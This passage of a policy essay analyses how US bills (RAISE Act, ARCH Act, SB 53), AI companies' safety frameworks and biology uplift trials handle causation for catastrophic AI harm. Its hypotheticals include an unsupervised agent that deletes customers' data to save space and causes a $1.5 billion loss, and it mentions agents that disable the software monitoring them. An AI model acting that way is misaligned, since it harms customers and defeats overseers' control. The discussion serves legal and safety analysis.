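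New York lost more than it gained from the amendment, which removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and the duty to put safeguards in place. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also added California's exclusion for public information and its single-incident requirement. Without that requirement, the first version could have covered a series of small, linked poisonings. The first version also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs if their training cost more than $5 million. These models are now covered only if they pass the 10^26 threshold themselves.

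One sentence about blame survived almost unchanged, so a large developer may still assert that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for the harm. The sentence does not specify when this argument succeeds. As in California, a killer's choice is probably not always enough for it to succeed, because the weapons clause would then rarely apply.

### Strict liability still needs a cause

The Future of Life Institute's bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act*, is about compensation, which both versions of the RAISE Act left to other laws. It classifies training and releasing a frontier model as an "abnormally dangerous activity", a category that in American law includes blasting with explosives. A developer is strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault, for all catastrophic harm "caused by" its model. Victims can sue individually or as a class, and developers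 cannot use contracts to shift the cost to customers.

The ARCH Act contains no uplift test and no exclusion for public information. Section 4 also bars the developer of the unsupervised agent from arguing in its defence that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because the records of design, training and safety decisions are inside the companies. This is a good reason not to make victims prove negligence or a defect. But the companies also hold the conversations that would show what a model told the attackers, and the bill doesn't help victims obtain them, require companies to keep logs, or create a presumption of causation. Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*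 says that plaintiffs in toxic-substance cases must prove factual causation even where the proof is difficult, and a judge would probably expect the same here.

The but-for test would also raise again the question of whether the information was already public. If the group in the assisted attack could have found everything in a library, a developer would argue that the model did not cause the deaths. The ARCH Act would require the victims to show that the library would not have been enough, whereas under SB 53 a developer that relies on public sources probably has to produce them.

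Strict liability shortens the trial over the unsupervised agent, because the victims have little left to prove once logs connect the agent to the $1.5 billion loss. It helps them much less in the assisted attack, where the parties dispute what the group would have done without the model.

Proof of causation also affects whether a harm is large enough to count. If an attack that killed 200 people would have killed 120 without the model, the model caused only 80 deaths. That is below the bill's threshold of 100, so the developer would argue that the bill does not apply.

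The bill adds up deaths from all of a developer's models over any 12 months, even if they come from separate events. This covers repeated poisonings, which a single-incident rule would miss, but it also covers much that few people would call a catastrophe. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could pass 100 deaths in a year through bad medical advice alone. An international agreement that copied this rule would not be limited to catastrophes, and it would draw governments into disputes about ordinary product safety that they had meant to handle domestically.

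### Whether the killer's choice matters under the ARCH Act

The ARCH Act does not mention human attackers. The institute clearly expected it to apply to them, since its summary gives helping to develop a bioweapon as an example of AI causing catastrophe. One of the bill's findings also attributes every catastrophic harm caused by an AI model to decisions by those who designed, trained and released it. But this finding applies only once someone has decided that the model caused the harm.

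The bill calls AI development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", so judges may also apply the common law's rules on harm caused by attackers, on which authorities are divided. Under the Restatement (Second), strict liability continues even if a third person's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct unexpectedly contributed to the harm, but deliberate conduct is not listed. In 1978 the Alaska Supreme Court nonetheless held companies strictly liable after thieves blew up the companies' explosives store to hide a theft. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected claims against manufacturers of the fertiliser in the Oklahoma City bomb, partly because the bombers' crime had broken the chain of causation.

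A developer would argue that its model was like the fertiliser, an ordinary product that murderers turned into a weapon far from its maker. Victims would reply that the model, unlike fertiliser, helped plan the attack and could have refused. The victims' argument is stronger if the model gave tailored help, but the bill contains no language they could cite to support it.

English judges have disagreed about "cause" in much the same way. In 1998 the House of Lords upheld a company's conviction for causing river pollution after an unknown person opened the unlocked tap on its diesel tank. The offence required no fault, and the Lords held that a stranger's deliberate act excuses the company only if it is extraordinary. In 2007 the Lords treated that case as specific to pollution law and decided that a man who handed a drug user a syringe of heroin had not caused the user's death, because the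 user had freely chosen to inject it. An English judge would therefore ask what a statute was for before deciding whether it made a supplier responsible for someone else's choice.

The drafters could settle the matter by adding to section 4 that a person's decision to inflict the harm is no defence. Some limit on liability might still be sensible, since a developer whose chatbot corrected the grammar of a ransom note could otherwise face a claim for the whole disaster. The second and third conditions of the first RAISE Act would provide one, but proving that a safeguard was reasonable would revive much of the argument about fault that strict liability is meant to avoid.

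### Dividing the cost among developers

Many AI products involve more than one developer, as when one company trains a model and publishes its weights and another trains it further. The ARCH Act makes all frontier developers in this "chain of development" jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect full damages from any one of them. A developer avoids this liability only if its contribution was so remote that no reasonable factfinder could call it a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to assign responsibility.

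Suppose the unsupervised agent came from two frontier developers, and its victims collect the full $1.5 billion from the first. That company can sue the second for a share based on "proportionate causal contribution". If a judge assigns 40% of the responsibility to the second company, the first recovers $600 million, or little or nothing if the second is bankrupt. The victims are paid in either case, provided one of the companies has the money.

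The but-for test cannot produce the 60–40 split. If the agent needed both the first company's general abilities and the second company's training to do the damage, each company was a but-for cause of all of it. The bill instead lists factors for a judge to consider, including each developer's contribution to the model's capabilities, its part in how the model was deployed, and how close its actions were to the harm. These factors are matters of degree, and the bill doesn't rank them.

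The chain includes only frontier developers. The ARCH Act exempts a small firm that removes a model's safeguards, or a bank that gives an agent access to every account and never checks it, though other laws may still make them liable. This spares victims from suing dozens of small companies. But the original developer may have to pay for a disaster that resulted mostly from someone else's carelessness, and the bill gives it a right to recover only from other developers.

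It is unclear whether the rule for open-weight models adds to the general rule or replaces it. Under the open-weight rule, a developer that publishes weights is liable for "all reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of models derived from it, within five years. The general rule has neither a foreseeability requirement nor a five-year limit. If the open-weight rule is an addition, it mainly confirms that derived models count. If it is a replacement, a company that publishes its weights faces a more lenient standard than one that keeps them private. The institute's summary describes the rule as carrying responsibility, which suggests an addition, but a developer's lawyer would argue that a specific rule normally prevails over a general one.

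### The test events under both texts

The two attack cases again involve a chemical weapon. The table assumes that the ordinary civil standard applies and that the victims suing under the ARCH Act live in a state that has passed it.

| Event | First RAISE Act (June 2025) | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted attack | Covered if the attack was foreseeable as probable and a safeguard could have prevented it | 60% is enough on the but-for test; the killers' choice may still be a defence |
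| Same attack, weaker model | Depends on which meaning of "substantial factor" a judge adopts | Victims probably fail at 29% |
| Interchangeable models | Depends on whether the misuse or the killings had to be preventable | Doubtful on a strict but-for test |
| Unsupervised agent | Covered if its conduct would be a listed kind of crime | Covered once logs connect the agent to the loss |

Under the ARCH Act, the rival developers cannot be made to share the cost of the interchangeable-models attack, because they did not help develop the model that the group used. The victims' best argument against that model's developer is the comparison with the late fire, which suggests that the developer is liable even though the group could have used a rival's model. The developer would reply that people are less predictable than fires.

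The first RAISE Act's clause on intervening actors does not apply to the unsupervised agent, since no human inflicted the harm. The state would have to match the agent's conduct to a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Many more crimes qualify than under SB 53, including recklessly damaging another person's property, so the agent that deletes its customers' data to save space might have been covered, if a judge could decide what recklessness means for software. Under the ARCH Act, the victims would not need to identify a crime, but they would have to show that lost data counts as damage to property.

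## AI companies' own thresholds: "uniquely enable" and comparison with competitors

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Because the developers write these frameworks themselves, the causal wording they choose can have legal force. That wording is often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They add that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework.

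### What each company asks

Meta began with a very strict test. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, first published in February 2025, based thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks that the company had described in advance, which it calls threat scenarios. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, quotes Meta's definition, under which a model was critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". That definition is in effect the but-for test, applied before any attack has happened.

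Meta replaced the test in April 2026. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is high-risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that the model is "a material factor" in the outcome. One part of the critical threshold still uses "uniquely enable", but the definition of that phrase no longer mentions "this particular model". Meta also softened its response to a critical model, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". California's legislators similarly paired the weaker verb "contribute" with lighter duties in a bill.

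The framework does not quantify "substantially" or "material." It also uses "materially enable" in a passage on safeguards and "meaningfully contribute" in one on chemical and biological weapons. A judge enforcing the framework would have to decide whether these phrases mean the same thing.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, says a model reaches the critical level for weapons of mass destruction if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote sets the baseline as a world without generative AI, so the availability of rival chatbots does not affect whether a model reaches that level. The company does consider rival models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If similar models are already public and have few safeguards, it reasons that its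 own release probably adds little risk. A model could therefore cross the threshold and still be released with weaker safeguards than it would need if it had no rivals.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines high risk in cybersecurity by what a model can do. A model qualifies if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) classify this wording as having no counterfactual, and point out that the same model could meet it without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold. The word "existing" suggests a comparison, but a developer could dispute whether a bottleneck still exists once a rival's model has removed it. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI does name a baseline, the tools available in 2021.

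OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules, so the framework's wording may change.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The previous version described the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" destructive cyberattacks but did not decide where the threshold lay, and Anterola and colleagues found that the new version has no cyber threshold. But in a proposal to legislators that June, Anthropic (2026) recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, which covers some cyberattacks.

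Microsoft's and Amazon's February 2025 frameworks compare a model with other available resources. Microsoft considers the uplift over current tools and information, explicitly including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model provides material uplift beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search, and Williams and colleagues think those tools might include other AI models. Both baselines rise as the available tools improve, so a model that would have crossed the threshold one year might not cross it the next.

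### Why no model is unique

Suppose three developers make the interchangeable models. As under the but-for test, each can say that a group it refused would go to one of the others and still succeed 5 times in 100. Together, the three models have raised the success rate from 2 in 100 to 5 in 100, which means three more successful attacks and 600 more deaths for every 100 attempts. None of the models uniquely enables the attack, so no developer has a duty to prevent this added harm.

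The order of release also matters. If developer A releases first, its model has no rivals and may cross the threshold. If developer B then releases an equally capable model, B's model never crosses the threshold, and A's falls back below it without having changed. Developers therefore have a reason to let someone else release first. If the other model is open-weight, the exemption is permanent.

Even a model without rivals might not meet the 2025 definition. Two groups in 100 succeed without AI, so a literal reader could say that this kind of attack already occurs without the model, and that a model that raised the success rate from 2% to 50% would not uniquely enable it. The company could avoid this result by describing the scenario more narrowly, for example as an attack by people with no scientific training, but then the threshold would depend on how the company wrote its scenarios. The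 "net new" criterion in Meta's new framework has the same difficulty. It includes an outcome only if people could not already bring it about at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI.

"Substantially contribute" fixes part of the problem, because a factor can be material without being essential. But rival models could still affect the result if the control group uses them. Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". If the control group used B's model, a study of A's model would find 5 successes in 100 in both groups, and so no uplift. To avoid this, testers would have to remove A's model and every comparable one from the control group, which means choosing a different baseline.

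### Four baselines for one model

The table applies four baselines that Williams and colleagues describe to the same new model. Attackers using this model succeed 5 times in 100. The figures for older models are invented, as are those in the test events.

| Baseline | Successes per 100 under the baseline | Added by the new model | Probability of causation | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
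| No AI | 2 | 3 | 60% | Yes |
| Models of 2023 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 52% | Yes, narrowly |
| The company's previous model | 4 | 1 | 20% | No |
| A competitor's equal model | 5 | 0 | 0% | No |

The no-AI baseline is the most stable, but it is becoming less realistic. Testers would need control participants who can work without AI, and ordinary search engines now include AI-written answers. A baseline from a fixed year is somewhat less artificial and still excludes competitors' later models. But someone would have to keep the old models running, and negotiators would argue about the year, since a later one usually means a higher baseline and less measured uplift.

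Comparing a model with the company's previous one is a suitable way to decide whether an update needs new safety tests. As a threshold for danger, it allows small increases to add up. If each model raises attackers' success rate by a quarter over the last, four generations raise it from 2% to 4.9%, though no single model comes close to doubling it. Google DeepMind reduces this problem by comparing each new version with the last one that was fully assessed, rather than the last one released, so several small improvements can together trigger a new assessment.

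Companies also compare models with human experts, as Meta does for professional-level hacking challenges. The comparison can show that a model could replace an expert, but not whether attackers already had access to one.

### Lowering safeguards because a competitor did

When Williams and colleagues reviewed AI companies' frameworks in October 2025, at least six referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and concluding that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and share information to support its claim.

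Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. By May 2025, the policy also allowed this if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic promised that if it loosened its restrictions for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that, under the rewritten policy, the company would no longer pause development for lack of safeguards if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

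The companies have a reasonable case for comparing their models with competitors'. Safeguards cost money, slow a release and sometimes block legitimate researchers. If every attacker can get the same help elsewhere, one company's safeguards have these drawbacks without saving anyone. Careful companies might also lose customers to careless ones, which would leave more people using the worst-protected models. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2026 description of safety as "a collective action problem". The argument is strongest for protection against theft, since guarding a model's weights achieves little if anyone can download an equivalent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow comparison with open models on security, but it is less clear whether it does for other safeguards.

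Before relying on such a clause, according to Williams and colleagues, a company must make three difficult judgements:

1. The rival's model has crossed the danger threshold. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it was still determining whether the model needed them. A company that relied on a rival's publicity could easily overestimate the rival's model.
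2. The rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders cannot detect all the others by using the model. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring their own.
3. Lowering one's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. For misuse, this requires attackers to know about the weaker model, to be able to switch to it easily and to gain nothing from using both.

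The effect of weakening safeguards depends partly on what attackers know. Suppose three equally capable models each block 90% of dangerous requests, and an attacker picks one at random and asks once. The chance of getting help is 10%. If one developer weakens its safeguards so that they block only 50%, the chance rises to 23%. If the other two then lower theirs to 55%, the chance doubles to 47%, although each could say that a worse model was already on the market. Their changes would have made no difference only if every attacker had known which model was weakest and used it.

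Models can also be more useful to attackers in combination. One might be better at planning and another at writing software, so lowering the safeguards on both could help attackers more than lowering them on just one.

The competitor defence is weakest for harm that no user intends, because that harm can add up across models. An attacker who uses one chatbot may not need another, but two unsupervised agents can each cause $1.5 billion of damage. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each have a 1% chance of causing a loss of control. The combined risk is almost 2% if the chances are independent, and perhaps more if the models interact. Bad medical advice also harms more people as more people use the models that give it.

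Williams and colleagues expect standards to erode even if companies' judgements are perfect. One company could abandon its safeguards and the rest could quickly follow, so the least responsible developer would set the standard for the industry. Or each company could make small reductions, each reasonable by itself, that add up to a large risk without anyone noticing. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards in one step, but it can lower them further whenever the rival does. Stelling and colleagues also warn of collective weakening, and found that some companies had already weakened their commitments without clear justification.

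### The defence in other industries

Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Some regulation does compare companies, but by a different standard, such as the principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Under that rule, an AI developer would have to match good current practice and could not use the worst model on the market as its benchmark.

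The airline comparison fits accidents better than attacks, because a group that one chatbot refuses may get the same help from another, while a passenger killed by one airline gains nothing from another's safety record. Williams and colleagues offer a closer case. A worker inhales asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the fatal disease. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have died anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. The analogy is imperfect because all five mines exposed the worker, while the two rival models in the test event gave the attackers nothing. It supports holding A responsible for the help its model gave, but not holding B and C liable.

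Biosecurity is a partial exception, because regulators may accept the small extra risk of one more laboratory working with a virus that several already handle. But these laboratories work under strict supervision, while an AI company that points to a competitor to justify a risk usually decides for itself whether the justification is good enough.

A company that weakens its safeguards may also make a later lawsuit harder to defend, because it could hardly claim that a danger it had identified and protected against was unforeseeable.

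### One state stays outside

Suppose every state with advanced AI developers except one joins a catastrophe-only agreement. A developer in the remaining state then publishes the weights of a model as capable as any developed in the member states.

A no-AI baseline would still cover the members' models, because it leaves the foreign model out of the comparison. But attackers could download the foreign model, so the members would be paying for safeguards that stopped only attackers who did not know about it or could not run it. The members' developers would press them to withdraw. The same would happen under a fixed-year baseline if the foreign model appeared after the chosen year, and any later proposal to update the year would become a dispute about whether to count that model.

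If the agreement compared each model with its developer's previous one, the foreign release would have no direct effect. But if the outsider later joined, its dangerous model would become its own baseline, and only further improvements would count against it. A new company with no previous model would have no baseline.

The competitor baseline would be the worst choice, because one foreign release would reduce the measured uplift of every equal or weaker model to zero. A member government that disliked the rules would have a reason to welcome such a release, or to help fund it.

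A better arrangement might follow Google DeepMind's two stages. Negotiators could use a no-AI or fixed-year baseline to decide which models the agreement covers, and consider foreign models only when deciding how strict the safeguards must be. A developer that wanted weaker safeguards would have to prove to an inspectorate that the three judgements were correct. As in the export-control test, only models from outside the membership would count, and any relief would expire after a set period. Agents that might escape control would get no relief, because damage by a foreign agent would not replace damage by a domestic one.

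The inspectorate could also borrow a rule from Meta's cyber tests. If a model, given ten tries, solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, Meta treats it as high-risk and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete. This rule holds the model back while its risk is uncertain, whereas a rule that required proof of uplift first would leave it on sale.

### The test events under company wordings

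Company frameworks are meant to be used before a release, so the table assumes testers already know the success rates. In the two attack cases, the group again uses a chemical weapon.

| Wording | Assisted attack | Interchangeable models | Unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 2025, "uniquely enable" | Doubtful, since some groups succeed without AI | Not met | No category for loss of control |
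| Meta 2026, "substantially contribute" | Probably met | Probably met, unless the control group uses rival models | Met if the agent could defeat testing or monitoring |
| Google DeepMind, uplift without generative AI | Met if the harm counts as severe | Same, but rivals may justify weaker safeguards | Separate level for models that could undermine human control |
| OpenAI, tools of 2021 for chemical weapons | Probably met if the attackers are novices | Same, but the competitor clause may apply | Cyber wording met if the agent can automate serious attacks |
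| Microsoft and Amazon, uplift over available tools | Met if current tools offer less | Not met for Microsoft if a rival is open-weight; unclear for Amazon | Poor fit, because nobody receives the uplift |

The events could also be too small to count under a company's framework. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people or an agent that did $1.5 billion of damage would fall far below that level but pass California's thresholds. A treaty body therefore could not treat a model's low rating under a company framework as evidence that it fell outside an agreement with lower thresholds.

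The wording of the threshold matters most for the interchangeable models. They do not meet Meta's original test, but on the same facts they meet Google DeepMind's because its baseline excludes rival models. For the unsupervised agent, the choice of baseline hardly matters, and under the newer frameworks the question is instead whether people could lose control of the model. Meta looks for specific failures, such as an agent that disables the software monitoring it. The agent that deletes its customers' data to save space would not meet that description if it stayed within its permissions and hid nothing, so the company frameworks would probably not cover it, just as SB 53 does not.

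## Biology trials: turning measured uplift into proof of causation

The success rates in the test events are invented. Researchers have to measure them for real models, and they have tried hardest in biology, because many people fear that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through work that used to need a specialist. Since no ethical experiment can have people carry out attacks, volunteers do harmless laboratory tasks or write plans, and researchers compare those who have an AI model with those who have only the internet.

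A court or treaty body could put the trial results into the formula for the probability of causation, but the resulting percentage often means less than it appears to.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came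 from.

The researchers preregistered their main measure, the number of people who completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

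In four of the five individual tasks, however, more people succeeded with AI models than without, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. People with models also got further before failing. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step with models than without.

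Because so few people finished the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing the results. They estimate that AI models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true figure with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI models help at all, meaning a ratio above 1, is 85.5%. An analysis devised after seeing the results deserves less trust than a preregistered one, because researchers can pick a method that happens to show a pattern. However, the alternative methods Hong and colleagues tried gave similar pooled estimates.

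### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence, and they recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. But the tasks were much harder than experts and a pilot had suggested, and with so few successes the trial lost most of its power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

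Seven more successes among the 77 people with AI models would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to above 2. The reported P value of 0.759 means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a result at least this good about three times in four. It does not mean there is a 76% chance that the models were useless.

The trial could also have understated or overstated what an attacker would gain. The participants were not very good at using the models, and 40% of them never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Those who used the models more did not do better, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users might have gained more. But the participants were given a fully equipped laboratory, while an attacker would have to buy materials and set one up. The models are also out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against treating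 their result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

The trial has another weakness as evidence in a lawsuit. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and switch between them, so the result measures the effect of having all three companies' models compared with having no AI. A victim suing one company would need to know what that company's model added, which the trial can't show.

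### Smaller trials and paper plans

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. On the first attempt, three of the five with an AI model completed a common three-day procedure, compared with one of the five without. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four. The paper's summary says three of the five without AI had succeeded after a second attempt, but the successes it reports for each attempt add up to two. The ratio of the success rates with and without AI after two attempts is therefore either 1.3 or 2, and one participant's result determines whether the probability of causation is 25% or 50%.

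Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal significance tests do not make sense for studies like theirs, because people differ too much and the groups will always be small. They prefer to observe how a model's help changes what people do. Such evidence might suit a tribunal better than a ratio. If the logs in the assisted attack showed that the model diagnosed the fault that had defeated the group for months, investigators would have evidence about that group rather than novices in general.

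Anthropic also ran a laboratory pilot in 2024 in which eight people carried out basic procedures. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) reports no evidence of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, which left little room for uplift to show.

Trials of written plans are cheaper, and their uplift ratios are larger. Anthropic described one in the May 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants in groups of 8 to 10 each had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons, and specialists at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift from Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, was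 1.70 times. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

These results differ from those of early 2024, when the models were much weaker. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared 15 teams of mock attackers and found no significant difference between those with a chatbot and those without. OpenAI tested 100 biology experts and students and found small gains that were not statistically significant.

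Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary, protocols written with the model contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.5 for those written with an earlier Claude model and 11.6 for those written with the internet alone. *RSP Evaluations*, another unofficial summary, gives almost the same figures for the two models and reports that no plan in the scenario trial was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

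Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI models answered about 17% correctly and those without about 5%. The paper's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and the formula needs a ratio of rates, which is about 3.4. The gap between the two ratios is small here but would be large for tasks that most people complete.

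In one of the eight sets of problems, the AI group did no better. Both groups had received the scientific paper behind the problems, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models' usual advantage lay in finding such a source. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected that set. If their explanation is right, a developer could argue under California's public-information exclusion that its model had only found what was already public.

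*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and a consultancy, is the largest study of written plans. In it, 527 novices were asked to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and experts rated the plans without knowing which ones had AI help. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale, both for plans written from scratch with the model and for existing plans revised with it. Only radiological plans met that test, and biological plans showed no material uplift. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a new round of tests.

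On a scale from 0 to 100% chance of success, the 10% rule requires a rise of ten percentage points. The assisted attack's rise from 2% to 5% would therefore not be material, although the model accounts for three of every five successes. One panel of experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon, so a ten-point rise was impossible on that panel's figures. The plans could have met the rule only through other ratings, such as accuracy.

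Experts also judged the model's instruction equal to an expert's in 19% of the biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones. SB 53's weapons clause, which depends on the quality of the help rather than its effect, could therefore cover a model that does not meet Amazon's test for uplift.

### What the ratios convert to

The table puts each ratio into the formula as if it compared success rates.

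| Result | Ratio | Probability of causation | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, three central tasks | 0.79 | None | Completion rates |
| Laboratory trial, typical task | 1.4 | 29% | Estimated success rates for one task |
| Same, upper end of the interval | 2.62 | 62% | Estimated success rates for one task |
| Los Alamos pilot, first attempt | 3 | 67% | Completion rates, ten people |
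| Claude Opus 4, weapons plans | 2.5 | 60% | Marks out of 100 |
| Computer-based biology problems | 3.4 | 71% | Correct answers |

The formula gives 29% for the typical laboratory task and 60% for Claude Opus 4, the same figures as for the weaker and stronger models in the assisted attack. But only the 29% comes from people doing laboratory work. The 60% comes from marks given to plans, and it is not a sound probability of causation because a plan with 63 marks is not 2.5 times as likely to work as one with 25. If success means a plan without critical failures, neither group produced one, so the formula can't be applied.

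The probability of causation depends heavily on the measure used, as failure counts show. If critical failures occur independently and one is enough to ruin a protocol, an average of 4.3 failures leaves a 1.4% chance of having none, while an average of 11.6 leaves about 1 chance in 100,000. A failure-free protocol is then well over 1,000 times more likely with the model, and the probability of causation is 99.9%, although the model cut mistakes by only 63%. The assumption is crude, but an average allows no better conversion.

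An attacker has to complete a chain of steps, so the ratio for one task also doesn't measure an attack's chance of success. If an attack had five independent steps and the model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by 5.4, and the probability of causation would be 81%. With every step at the bottom of the interval, 0.74, the model would cut the chance to about a fifth of what it was without the model, and with every step at the top, it would multiply the chance by 123.

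The laboratory trial suggests that multiplying ratios across steps would mislead. The statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three central tasks, while 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 gives about 2.7. Part of the reason may be that able people tend to complete several tasks with or without help, so the steps are not independent. A step that AI doesn't help with, such as obtaining a controlled material, would lower every group's chance of success without changing the ratio. If attackers can keep trying, those without AI may catch up, which would bring the ratio closer to 1.

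Trials also assign participants the task, so they can't measure whether a model leads more people to attempt an attack. If the group in the assisted attack would never have started without the model, its chance of success without it was zero, and the probability of causation is 100% regardless of the uplift measured in trials. These trials are irrelevant to the case of the unsupervised agent.

### The doubling rule and its critics

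In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused two children's limb defects. The judges wanted evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar position in another Bendectin case in 1997 and would not rely on a study whose 95% confidence interval included a ratio of 1.

A claimant who relied on the laboratory trial would fail under either ruling, because the estimate of 1.4 is well below 2 and the interval includes 1. A statistically significant result might not be enough either. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the models' advantage in growing cells was significant, but the ratio was only 1.28, which converts to a 22% probability of causation. The rule is almost impossible to satisfy for that task, because when 55% of people succeed without AI, even a model that made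 success certain would reach a ratio of only 1.8.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the 1980s that the formula can miss harm that an exposure brings forward. Suppose 2 groups in 100 eventually succeed whether or not they use a model, but those who use it succeed a year sooner. The ratio is 1, so the formula gives zero, even though the model changed the date, and perhaps the victims, of every attack. The six days saved in growing cells are a small example of the same effect.

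Other critics object to the all-or-nothing result. A model that uniformly raised success by 40% would cause about 29 of every 100 successful attacks made with it, yet under the doubling rule its developer would pay for none of them. Legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed in 1984 that defendants in such cases pay each victim in proportion to the probability of causation, which here means about 29% of the loss. The argument for the doubling rule is that a judge who held the developer liable in all 100 cases would be wrong in about 71.

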